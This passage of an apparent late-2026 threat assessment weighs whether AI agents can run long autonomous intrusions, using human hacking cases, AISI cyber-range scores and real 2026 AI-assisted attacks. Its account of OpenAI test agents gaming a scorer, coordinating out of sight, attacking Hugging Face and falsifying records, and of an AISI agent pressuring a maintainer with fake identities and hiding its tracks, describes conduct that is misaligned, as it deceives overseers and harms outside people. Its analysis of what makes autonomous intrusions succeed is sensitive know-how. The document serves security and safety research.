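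Conti employed testers who rechecked its software about every four hours. The Lazarus Group sent itself test copies of some of its phishing emails, but at least one later email still misspelled the fake applicant's name. A system of agents could review its work more often than either group did, and a language model would rarely make a spelling mistake like "fandation". But agents that run on the same model tend to make the same errors, so a second agent might approve a false finding that a sceptical colleague would have questioned.

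A scaffold can easily copy a human hacking team's division of labour by assigning each agent a role in its instructions. *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication Network* (2026) summarises earlier research on the leak that describes Conti as a hierarchy with defined roles. Unlike people, the agents won't burn out or leak the chat logs in protest. However, human specialists also differ in experience. According to The Daily Beast, the GRU handed the Guccifer 2.0 persona to a more experienced officer after its hasty start, and the writing improved. Calling one copy of a model a senior tester doesn't make it know more than the other copies, so using several different models would probably help more.

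An unaided system could also keep spare footholds. The group that Volexity expelled got back into the think tank twice, and at least three computers at Bangladesh Bank tried to download the file from the job applicant's email. But each extra foothold is one more thing for defenders to find and for the agents to keep track of.

The Lazarus Group also had other victims to turn to when an intrusion failed. It got into a bank in the Philippines but didn't transfer any money. In October 2017, it moved about $60 million out of a bank in Taiwan, according to Radio Free Asia's *US Charges Three North Korean Spies for Attempted Cybertheft of $1.3B Worldwide*. A group that will rob any bank can fail at most of them and still make money, but agents that need one particular network can't make up for failing there by attacking another.

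Patience should be the easiest of these traits for an agent to reproduce. The Lazarus Group began researching Bangladeshi banks about 16 months before the theft, and an agent could wait that long without getting bored, if its notes stayed accurate. It would also have to keep its own servers running and pay for them. Conti's staff could ask a manager for the money, but an unaided agent would have to earn or steal it.

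### What the record leaves out

These cases overrepresent campaigns in which someone slipped up, because nobody writes a report about an intrusion that nobody detects. They therefore make human intruders look clumsier than they are. In an extract published as Lawfare's *Mandiant Report on "APT1"*, Mandiant says that it had analysed APT1's intrusions against nearly 150 victims over seven years, and that these were probably a small fraction of the total.

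Governments may add to this impression through what they choose to publish. The Dutch defence minister said she was exposing the GRU's methods to hamper it, and publishing details such as a taxi receipt makes a professional service look foolish.

Many failures are missing from the public record too, which makes intruders look more successful than they are. The Lazarus Group failed to get into the defence company Lockheed Martin, and the FBI found no evidence that its attempts on the cinema chain AMC had succeeded. These attempts are public largely because investigators were tracing the email accounts behind the group's successful attacks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* describes that work. Most failed phishing emails are deleted, and nobody investigates who sent them.

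The two biases may not cancel out. Suppose investigators have documented 30 campaigns, 20 of which achieved their aim, and another 70 left no public record. If all 70 were undetected successes, the true success rate would be 90%. If they were all early failures, it would be 20%. Investigators couldn't tell from the 67% success rate among documented campaigns which figure is closer to the truth.

An error rate per step is even harder to estimate. Nobody outside these groups knows how many steps they took, and investigators can't see a wrong guess that an operator abandoned without touching the network. Conti's internal messages show some errors, but they don't include a count of successful tasks.

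The cases show that capable teams can make several mistakes in one campaign and still succeed, so an AI agent shouldn't have to be perfect to be taken seriously as an intruder. They don't show that an agent could succeed after making as many mistakes, because it would make different ones, with fewer spelling errors but perhaps more attempts to use passwords it had made up.

Penetration-testing companies could measure the human error rate directly if their testers logged every action and every error, including in tests where they never got in.

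## What AI agents achieve on simulated networks

Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising or testing attacks and defence, are the best source of evidence on how reliably AI agents carry out a whole intrusion. Researchers can record everything an agent does in a range, whereas investigators have no complete logs of human intruders' mistakes. Researchers can also repeat the same attack from the same starting point, which nobody can do against a real company. However, ranges are mostly smaller and less well defended than real networks.

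### How a range differs from a single challenge

Many tests of hacking skill are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player exploits a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each challenge tests a particular skill and is independent of the others. In a range, which is a simulated network, the agent has to get through many machines in sequence, as in a real intrusion, so an early error can spoil the later steps.

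According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a set of multi-stage tests, models commonly do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or fix errors they caused. AISI's April 2026 results fit this description. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges that no model could complete a year earlier, but it completed a simulated network called The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

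### AISI's ranges

AISI has published results for three ranges:

| Range | Model | Results published | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Spring 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Spring 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Spring 2026 | 3 of 10 |
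| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, and the designers planted a route for it to find.

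Cooling Tower is an industrial range with only seven steps. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer version was the first model to complete the range, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It completed this seven-step range half as often as the 32-step one, so the number of steps is a poor measure of a range's difficulty.

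These spring results are out of date. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that by the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 had nearly completed The Last Ones.

### What an average of 22 steps hides

The first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps in its ten attempts at The Last Ones. The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Three of Mythos Preview's runs completed all 32 steps, which raised its average. The other seven must have averaged about 18.

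The same model therefore took full control of the network in some runs and stopped little more than halfway in others. This inconsistency matters most to an intruder who is targeting one particular network.

The failed runs completed about 18 steps on average. If the agent had been equally likely to fail at every step, a 30% completion rate would imply a 96.3% chance of success per step, and the failed runs would have averaged about 12 steps. This suggests that failures were concentrated later in the attack, though seven failed runs are too few to be sure. Either a few later steps were much harder than the rest or the agent ran out of budget before it finished. If a few steps were much harder, a longer campaign would be more likely to fail only to the extent that it contained more of them.

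With only ten attempts, luck can also change a score considerably. A model with a true success rate of 45% would have about a one-in-four chance of completing three or fewer of the ten, and about the same chance of completing six or more. The two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be closer in ability than their scores on The Last Ones suggest, although the newer one's success on Cooling Tower is further evidence that it was better.

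### Whether agents fail or run out of budget

AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens. In the data that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, the limit covers both what the model reads and what it writes, and an agent rereads its record at every turn. If the record averages 50,000 tokens, an agent can take about 2,000 turns.

Mythos Preview was still making progress on average when it reached this limit, and AISI expects that it would have gone further with more tokens. Some of its runs may therefore be incomplete because of the token limit rather than the model's ability. McFadyen and colleagues argue that this problem grows as models improve, because newer models benefit more from a large token budget. So a test with a small budget can make a new model look only slightly better than an old one.

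A clearer example comes from the separate tasks AISI uses for its cyber time horizon estimate. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks but not the sixth. Without the limit, it solved the sixth on every attempt. A low score on that task would have looked like a lack of ability, but the model only needed more tokens.

More tokens don't always help. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI says such a stall could mean that the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't sustain its planning for that long. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by starting the model at step 12 with a correct account of the earlier steps. If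 it still failed, a lack of skill would be the more likely cause.

The steady gains from larger token budgets are good evidence that agents don't generally lose track of their plans after a few million tokens. An agent that had lost track would probably stop making progress, however many tokens it had left. But the gains are averages over several runs, so a few runs that keep advancing can raise the average while others repeat the same steps without progress.

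How an attacker uses the budget may also matter. McFadyen and colleagues compared long attempts with several shorter ones on the same total budget. Splitting the budget helped least on tasks in environments that keep the agent's changes, such as code repositories. A network also keeps an agent's changes, so one long run may be a better use of tokens than ten short ones. The alerts that ten attempts would set off are a further reason to prefer one run.

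A serious attacker could afford to exceed AISI's limit. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so a hundred runs would have cost about $8,500.

### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route, so the agents had to find weaknesses that the designers had missed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped build the range and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

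The range took five months to build, and AISI expected it to remain difficult for much longer than it did. When AISI first used the range, both Astra models solved it in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. AISI found that the models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which it hadn't seen in its ranges before.

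GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. These times measure how long the agent ran, so they aren't comparable with the 20 human hours for The Last Ones.

GPT-6 Astra, the slower model, is more relevant to long campaigns. In at least half of its completed runs, it worked for nearly two days or longer without human help and still reached the objective. An agent that regularly lost its place or based its plan on invented findings could hardly have succeeded eleven times out of eleven. The models may still have made such errors, but they must have fixed or worked around the ones that mattered.

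Success on one range can be a poor predictor of success on another. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones but failed every attempt at Zero Energy, although AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different instructions might have helped. The Astra models' performance could drop similarly on a network harder than Zero Energy.

Twelve successes in twelve attempts also don't establish that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable enough for a long campaign. A model with a true success rate of 78% would get the same result about 5% of the time. If a campaign amounted to ten networks like this in a row, a model with a 78% success rate on each would have an 8% chance of completing them all, while one with a 99% rate would have a 90% chance. Twelve attempts are too few to distinguish well between those two success rates.

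A model that succeeds every time on one difficult network can still fail often across a wider range of problems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged a 59% success rate on CyScenarioBench, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On challenges involving real software and hardware with no planted flaws, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 63% of the time at the easy level, 39% at the hard level and 0% at the elite level.

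AISI tested the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so the results are a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do. They are more useful for estimating what the models could do if someone removed the safeguards.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes two further limits. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team watched the network or responded. A configuration error also let the agents start with more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords or other credentials, but AISI says they effectively started with a foothold. The next version will test outside and inside starts separately.

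### How far behind open-weight models are

No provider could cut off an unaided agent running on an open-weight model. In summer 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on its cyber tests as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

Open-weight models trailed closed models by more on the ranges than on separate tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 from February on the separate tasks, but on The Last Ones it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the separate tasks but fell behind the older and weaker Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. Open-weight models may therefore be further behind in sustained work than in individual skills. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. It also made no special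 effort to maximize the open models' performance.

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were also cheaper to run than Opus. A run of 100 million tokens cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. About 70 DeepSeek runs would cost as much as one Opus run, but the extra runs would help little if they all stalled at the same step.

If a lag of four to seven months applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, an open-weight model would match it between about March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the large jumps that closed models have made since April 2026.

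### Ranges with active defenders

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends tests in which defenders respond to the attack. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, ran such tests in the spring. They attacked the same simulated networks with and without AI defenders to measure how much difference the defenders made.

On two networks from a public test platform, one with 6 machines and one with 30, the attacking agent captured every flag when nobody defended them and none against the most effective defence. In a military scenario from a commercial range provider, defence cut the number of machines the agent took over from 16 to zero. In a business scenario, the agent took over 45% fewer machines and progressed about a third as fast, but the defender didn't keep it out.

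On the public platform, each session lasted 60 minutes, and a defender running on Opus 4.6 took 4 to 15 minutes to initially secure the network. Delaying the attacker by an hour would have counted as complete prevention, but an intruder with six months could wait and try again. The commercial scenarios had no time limit, so the military result is stronger evidence, although that network was already well protected before the AI defender started work.

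The defenders also had unusual freedom to act. In one arrangement, a single agent had full administrative access to every machine and could change all of them at once, whereas a real security team would have to be more cautious.

Detection alone isn't enough to stop an attacker. In the business scenario, the smaller model alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did, but it didn't replace the stolen passwords and locked itself out of the network. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

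Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges like these will stay challenging because attackers and defenders benefit from the same improvements in AI. That is plausible, but their experiments don't show that both sides benefit equally. On the public platform, alias2-mini captured no flags as an attacker but defended as well as Opus 4.6, so defence was apparently easier there. In the business scenario, it defended less well than Opus 4.6. Better models could therefore help attackers more in some networks and defenders more in others.

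The attacking agents in these experiments were also weaker than the Astra models. AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time response to its ranges. Testing an Astra-level model under those conditions would be much more informative than another test on an undefended network.

### What the ranges leave out

AISI's ranges differ from a real campaign in ways that mostly make the agent's job easier:

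| What is missing | Effect on the agent's results |
|---|---|
| Defenders who respond | Makes them look better |
| A penalty for setting off alerts | Makes them look better |
| The need to gain entry | Makes them look better |
| Weeks of work in a changing network | Makes them look better |
| The size of a large company's network | Unclear |
| Real employees | Unclear |
| Internet access, in Zero Energy | Probably makes them look worse |
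| An unlimited token budget | Makes them look worse |

The first two omissions are probably the most important, because retrying helps an agent much more when a failure can't get it expelled, as the retry calculation in the section on irreversible mistakes showed. But an earlier attack can also make the next one easier if nobody cleans up after it. RAND's researchers observed one model using progress that another model had made on the same system.

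An agent that starts inside the network doesn't have to break in, a stage that has stopped many human intruders. This advantage may matter less for models as good as Astra at finding new flaws, but AISI's planned test from outside Zero Energy should give a better idea of how much it matters.

A large network could help or hurt an agent, because it has more weaknesses to find but also more to search and remember. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a test on a university network of 8,000 machines in which a team of AI agents outperformed nine of ten human participants, so size alone evidently doesn't defeat them. A lack of employees in a simulated company could also help or hurt, because there is nobody to notice strange behaviour but also nobody to deceive.

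The agents in Zero Energy couldn't look up documentation or download tools. AISI has reason to be careful about internet access, since its *Incident Report* says that agents in a July test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

Making a test last for weeks is harder than adding defenders to it. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so none of its runs can have lasted more than four days. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that staff replaced computers or changed their passwords during a run, so the agents' notes had little chance to go out of date. AISI could test how agents handle outdated notes without paying for weeks of computing. It could pause an agent halfway through a run, change part of the network as a company would over three weeks, and see whether the agent notices which of its notes are wrong.

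## How long real AI-run intrusions have lasted

In real intrusions, AI agents face conditions that the cyber ranges leave out, such as defenders who respond and networks that change, but these intrusions are much less well documented. Investigators often know how quickly an agent reached a certain point in a network, but not how long it worked in total, how often a person corrected it or what it got wrong. These gaps appear as "unknown" in the following table of cases from 2026.

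| Incident | Duration | Human role | Depth reached | Reported errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test agents attack Hugging Face | About five days, including preparation | None in the attack | The company's production systems | Days spent evading a check that didn't exist |
| AISI's test agents target an open-source project | Up to three days | None | None, since a reviewer refused the code | Made the reviewer suspicious |
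| Extortion of a cloud customer | 72 hours | One attacker | Databases copied, services blocked | Unknown |
| JADEPUFFER ransomware | Unknown | None between entry and extortion | Lateral movement, then destruction | A failed login, fixed in 31 seconds |
| Ransom attack on a business network | Under 10 hours | One attacker, share of the work unknown | The company's network | Unknown |
| An internet provider | 13 minutes for three servers, total unknown | Unknown | Subscriber records | Unknown |
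| exploit_agent | Unknown | Set-up only | Some data from victims | Unknown |
| Vapor Panda's espionage | At least 11 days, across more than 200 targets | Instructions at decision points | Backdoors at nine organisations | Some routes failed |
| Educational institutions in Africa and Latin America | Three to four days | Broke in by hand and set the goals | Accounts that control a whole network | Unknown |
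| Tajikistan's railway | About seven weeks | A person directed the agent | Several servers and a government document system | Unknown |

### Agents that nobody told to attack

In July, OpenAI tested how well its agents could exploit known software flaws. Some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigated. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, even though OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

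Many of these agents had impossible tasks because some of the flaws in the test turned out not to be exploitable. They looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. The first message appeared on the evening of 8 July, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July and seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

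The agents organised themselves well enough to keep large projects going for days. About ten hours after the first message, the agent that had started the board passed a file of its research to a newcomer, which became the main coordinator. The newcomer sent out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often delegated parts of them. The agents also developed conventions for claiming, pausing and vetoing work. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the rest.

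OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, and the new ones could read earlier agents' posts. These projects could therefore continue when some agents stopped, without requiring any single agent to stay coherent for five days. An unaided campaign could use a shared record in the same way.

Many of the agents' runs ended at the same time early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. The activity declined that day and the next, apparently not because the agents had lost track of what they were doing. The incident therefore shows that agents can coordinate for several days, but not how much longer they could have continued.

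Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they thought the scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained in an unintended way, so until 11 July they put most of their effort into deceiving it. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never set up this check, and the answers would have passed. Hundreds of agents planned around an untested claim for days, so adding more agents doesn't guarantee better checking.

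Some details of this account may be wrong. The researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to examine more than a thousand very long records, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the evaluated records. The length of the break-in is also uncertain. Hugging Face's forensics team found 4.5 days of activity in its production systems, longer than the main attack in METR's timeline.

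Later that month, agents with internet access acted against real people and organisations during a cyber range test at AISI. AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in a single run.

Most of the 19 actions were part of one effort by a single Mythos 5 agent between 25 and 28 July. The agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also left accounts and messages for other agents working on the same challenge, which later agents found and used.

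This agent kept pursuing its goal after a setback, and its work outlasted its run. But it never gained a foothold in the project, so this case doesn't show how well an agent would keep one. AISI also doesn't know to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional test. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think no legitimate solution existed.

### Quick intrusions by people using agents

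People were behind most of the other reported attacks. In Sygnia's 72-hour case, the attacker wanted to extort money from a company that ran its systems on Amazon's cloud. According to Muncaster, the attacker used AI on four tasks at once: finding passwords and keys, creating ways back in, copying databases, and disrupting services to show the victim what was possible. A lone person without AI would have had to do most of these one at a time. The company had gaps in its monitoring and was poorly prepared for an incident, so the case is weak evidence about well-run networks.

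eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026) describes another attacker who used agents to break into a company and demanded a ransom. Unit 42, which investigated, estimated that the intrusion would normally have taken about two weeks of human work. If that means one person working 40-hour weeks, it contained about 80 operator hours, a quarter of the 312 hours in the small team's six-month campaign from the section on operator hours. An intrusion that takes less than a day can therefore involve a substantial amount of work.

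The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) gives an even shorter time. An intruder planted backdoors on three servers at an internet provider within 13 minutes. Microsoft linked the intrusion to CyberStrikeAI, an open-source program that runs agents for security tests.

Many of the autumn's attacks involved a similar program called ARTEX. Its developer released it in July and withdrew it on 8 October, but copies had already spread. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a bulletin issued on 13 November, reports malicious use since at least August. Some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In attacks on South Korean financial institutions, they took personal information on about 67,000 people.

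The 13 minutes and the three hours measure how soon an intruder reached a certain level of access, not how long the intrusion lasted. An intruder who gains administrator rights in three hours may leave the same day or stay for months. The FBI also found that the agents didn't always reach that level of access, because security software blocked some of their attempts to reach the servers that manage a network's accounts.

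### How much the operators did

At least two attacks seem to have needed almost no human help. According to Fidelis Security, the security company Sysdig assessed that a single agent ran the JADEPUFFER ransomware attack, with nobody giving it commands between entry and extortion. In November, Otto reports, Google's analysts said they believed exploit_agent had carried out the first attack with no human involvement at any stage, including finding the flaw and writing the exploit.

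Someone had to set exploit_agent up, since one of its files had instructions on where to enter the keys for AI services, but it could have run the campaign unaided after that. Its victims were apparently French websites in media, entertainment and education, and its main job was fairly short and could be repeated against many targets. It could therefore run for months without any one intrusion lasting more than a day.

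Other attacks mixed human and automated work. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu) describes a ransomware attack in which a person was at the keyboard for some parts and an agent worked in a loop for others.

The most detailed evidence about this division of labour comes from Vapor Panda, an espionage group linked to China. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that the group used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. According to Zorz's summary of CrowdStrike's findings, *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days from 17 October. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group was active after breaking in at nine of them, where it installed a backdoor.

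A human operator chose the targets and stepped in at decision points with instructions in Chinese. For one Greek government body, the operator also gave the agents access data from 2022 that still worked and a key from an earlier leak. The agents probably couldn't have got either from the network before breaking in. Between instructions, the agents did a lot of work on their own, and when one route failed, they tried another. In one intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens, 14 times the limit AISI set for a whole run on its ranges.

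It is unclear how many of the 200 organisations the group got into. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) mentions press comments that about 70% of the targets, or roughly 140 organisations, showed some evidence of intrusion. CrowdStrike's count of nine confirmed cases may be much lower partly because it includes only organisations where the group is known to have kept working after getting in. *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports "extensive intrusions" at two Latin American foreign ministries, but notes that no victim or government had publicly confirmed the findings.

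The FBI says ARTEX needs minimal human interaction once someone has set the objective. Vapor Panda's operator was evidently more involved, whether by choice or necessity.

### The longest cases

Some intrusions involving agents lasted for weeks, but the agents' part in them was shorter or is hard to determine. Zorz also reports on the security company Kaspersky's investigation of a campaign against educational institutions. The intruders broke in by hand, spent about a day exploring and then did nothing for two weeks. They installed an agent only after that, and within three to four days they controlled the accounts that administer the whole network.

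The agent seems to have worked for only a small part of those days. It mapped the network in about five hours. A few days later, it spread to other machines, collected passwords and copied a database in less than an hour. That makes about six hours of known activity in at least 72. The operators restarted their control server mostly during business hours, so the agent may have spent much of the remaining time waiting for them.

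The known case closest to an agent keeping access for weeks occurred in Tajikistan. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments* that a group called Silent Lynx had extensive access to the national railway's network from at least mid-August to early October. An operator instructed an agent called Hermes in Russian and could do so from a phone. Hermes helped with reconnaissance, data collection and deleting traces.

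The intruders gained access to several servers. They also used one railway employee's password to enter the platform where Tajik government bodies exchange documents, and downloaded thousands of documents that the Defence Ministry had received or processed in 2026.

We don't know how much of this depended on Hermes. A stolen password works until someone changes it, even if no agent is active, and the operator could tell Hermes what to do next whenever it lost its place. Hermes may have done dozens of short jobs within a long campaign run by people. If it was active throughout, the group kept its access for about seven weeks despite the agent's mistakes, which is encouraging for attackers willing to supervise an agent.

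The security company TrendAI found a similar pattern when it examined three attackers' servers. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) summarises the results:

| What the AI did | How long the activity lasted |
|---|---|
| Helped to write tools and scripts | At least six campaigns between January and October |
| Helped a person with planning and tools | One campaign of 24 days |
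| Ran the whole process with 44 agents | A short period in October |

The more the AI did, the shorter the activity was. In the last case, the agents tested the defences of at least 19 organisations and wrote a report on each in the same format. Three attackers are too few to establish a trend, and they probably had different aims, but they show that a long campaign can involve AI without agents running it.

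### Why most of the reported intrusions are short

The reports mostly describe agents working for hours or days, often against many targets, possibly because agents can't work usefully in one network for weeks. None of these cases establishes that an agent has done so without human help, but they don't show agents becoming ineffective after a few days either. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face stopped because their runs ended, and several of the other attackers had apparently got what they wanted.

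Attackers also tend to use weaker models than the best available. According to the FBI, DeepSeek's Flash models are the most common on the attackers' ARTEX systems that researchers have examined, because they are cheap, capable enough and don't visibly refuse such work. On AISI's ranges, the larger DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than much older closed models. Even if these agents can't sustain a long campaign, the best agents of late 2026 may be able to.

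Cost probably isn't what keeps the intrusions short. GPT-6 Astra cost roughly $10 an hour on the Zero Energy range, and at that rate four weeks of continuous work would cost less than $7,000. Le Monde Informatique's *Artex* (2026) puts the AI cost of some ARTEX campaigns at up to $1,500. Four weeks would cost more than that, but a ransomware gang could easily afford it.

Intrusions may also be short because attackers prefer them that way. A gang that wants a ransom gains little by staying after it has copied the files. TrendAI observes that with AI "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors", and an agent can try another hundred organisations with little extra effort. If only one in twenty is easy to enter, that yields about five more victims, while spending three more weeks on a single well-defended company may yield nothing.

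Spies have more reason to stay in a network, but they don't need an agent to be active the whole time, because they can leave a backdoor and return when they want something. According to Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), groups including China's Salt Typhoon used ARTEX to speed up their existing work on reconnaissance, passwords and web applications. People presumably still did the rest of the work.

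The agents that chose their own targets focused more narrowly. About 700 of OpenAI's agents concentrated on one company, and AISI's agent kept returning to one open-source project. Two incidents are weak evidence, but they suggest that the preference for many targets comes from the operators rather than the models.

Some long campaigns may also have gone undetected, because noisy intrusions are easier to catch. Investigators learned about exploit_agent, Vapor Panda, Silent Lynx and TrendAI's three cases from servers the attackers had left exposed. An operator careful enough to run a quiet six-month campaign would be less likely to make that mistake.

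Investigators may not see all of a campaign they find. CrowdStrike published its report on 29 October, within about two days of the end of Vapor Panda's 11 days of observed activity. The group may well have continued after that, so 11 days is a minimum.

The tools are also so new that there has hardly been time for anyone to discover a long campaign. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) says that as recently as September, the company's analysts described attackers as only beginning to move from basic prompting to agents. By mid-November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were increasingly deploying systems of several autonomous agents.

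Mandiant's median dwell time for espionage was 122 days in 2025. As a rough calculation, suppose that AI-run espionage began in mid-August 2026, that new intrusions started at a steady rate, and that defenders found half of the remaining hidden ones every 122 days. By 5 December, they would have found only about 26% of the intrusions, and the median dwell time of those would be about 28 days. The public record would therefore make AI-run intrusions look less than a quarter as long as they really were.

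The fact that the tools are recent therefore helps explain why nobody has reported an agent staying in a network for six months. It doesn't explain why so many attackers finished within hours, which probably has more to do with the attackers' aims and the agents' speed. People may have kept stepping in because of the agents' limits, but operators might also want to control an intrusion into a foreign ministry themselves, even if the agent could manage without them.

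CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of Vapor Panda's agents, so it could help settle this by counting how many of the operator's instructions corrected a mistake and how many set a new goal. If most were corrections, the agents needed the help, but if most set new goals, the agents might have continued alone with a broader objective.

### Operational technology

The railway intrusion had the most obvious potential for physical effects. Antoniuk reports that the intruders took login databases, internal documents and operational reports, but doesn't mention any effect on trains or signals. But Silent Lynx had configured Hermes to run certain potentially destructive commands without asking for approval, so a mistake could have done unintended damage.

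The FBI lists energy and manufacturing among the sectors that ARTEX users have attacked. One of Vapor Panda's operations covered 19 American organisations, some of them in the nuclear sector. But energy companies also have ordinary office networks, so neither fact shows that an agent reached a computer that controls equipment.

A lack of visible effects is weak evidence that no AI agent has reached a control system. Volt Typhoon's human operators spent years collecting documents about control systems without causing a disruption. If an agent did the same, the intrusion might at first look like ordinary file theft.

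## Task-length trends and how far they can be extended

In most of the intrusions reported in 2026, AI agents worked for hours or days. Whether they can soon work for weeks depends partly on how fast they are improving, which researchers often measure with time horizons. The longest horizons have been doubling every few months, and at that pace they would reach a working month during 2027. But applying this projection to an intrusion requires several assumptions that nobody has tested.

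### How researchers measure a time horizon

METR asks the professionals who attempt its tasks to work as quickly as possible, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of two hours and eight hours give a length of four hours. Each model then attempts every task several times, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from nearly 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones:

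success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are the values that best fit the model's results. When t equals h, success is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The value of β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting success to 80% gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

METR's published 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is about a tenth as long as the 50% horizon, which implies a β of about 0.6.

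A 27-hour horizon means that an agent would complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. It doesn't measure how long the agent can run. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and an agent that checks a web page once an hour for a year is still doing a very short task.

Under METR's definition, solving a thousand separate one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share the work. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who knows what has already failed can understand.

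By the same definition, an agent that spends an hour attacking each of a thousand companies hasn't done a thousand-hour task. A six-month campaign may also be a shorter task than six months of work. In the earlier example of a medium-sized team, only 240 of the 2,080 operator hours had to be done in sequence. Time spent waiting doesn't count toward a task's length, although an agent's notes can go out of date while it waits.

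### Three series of measurements

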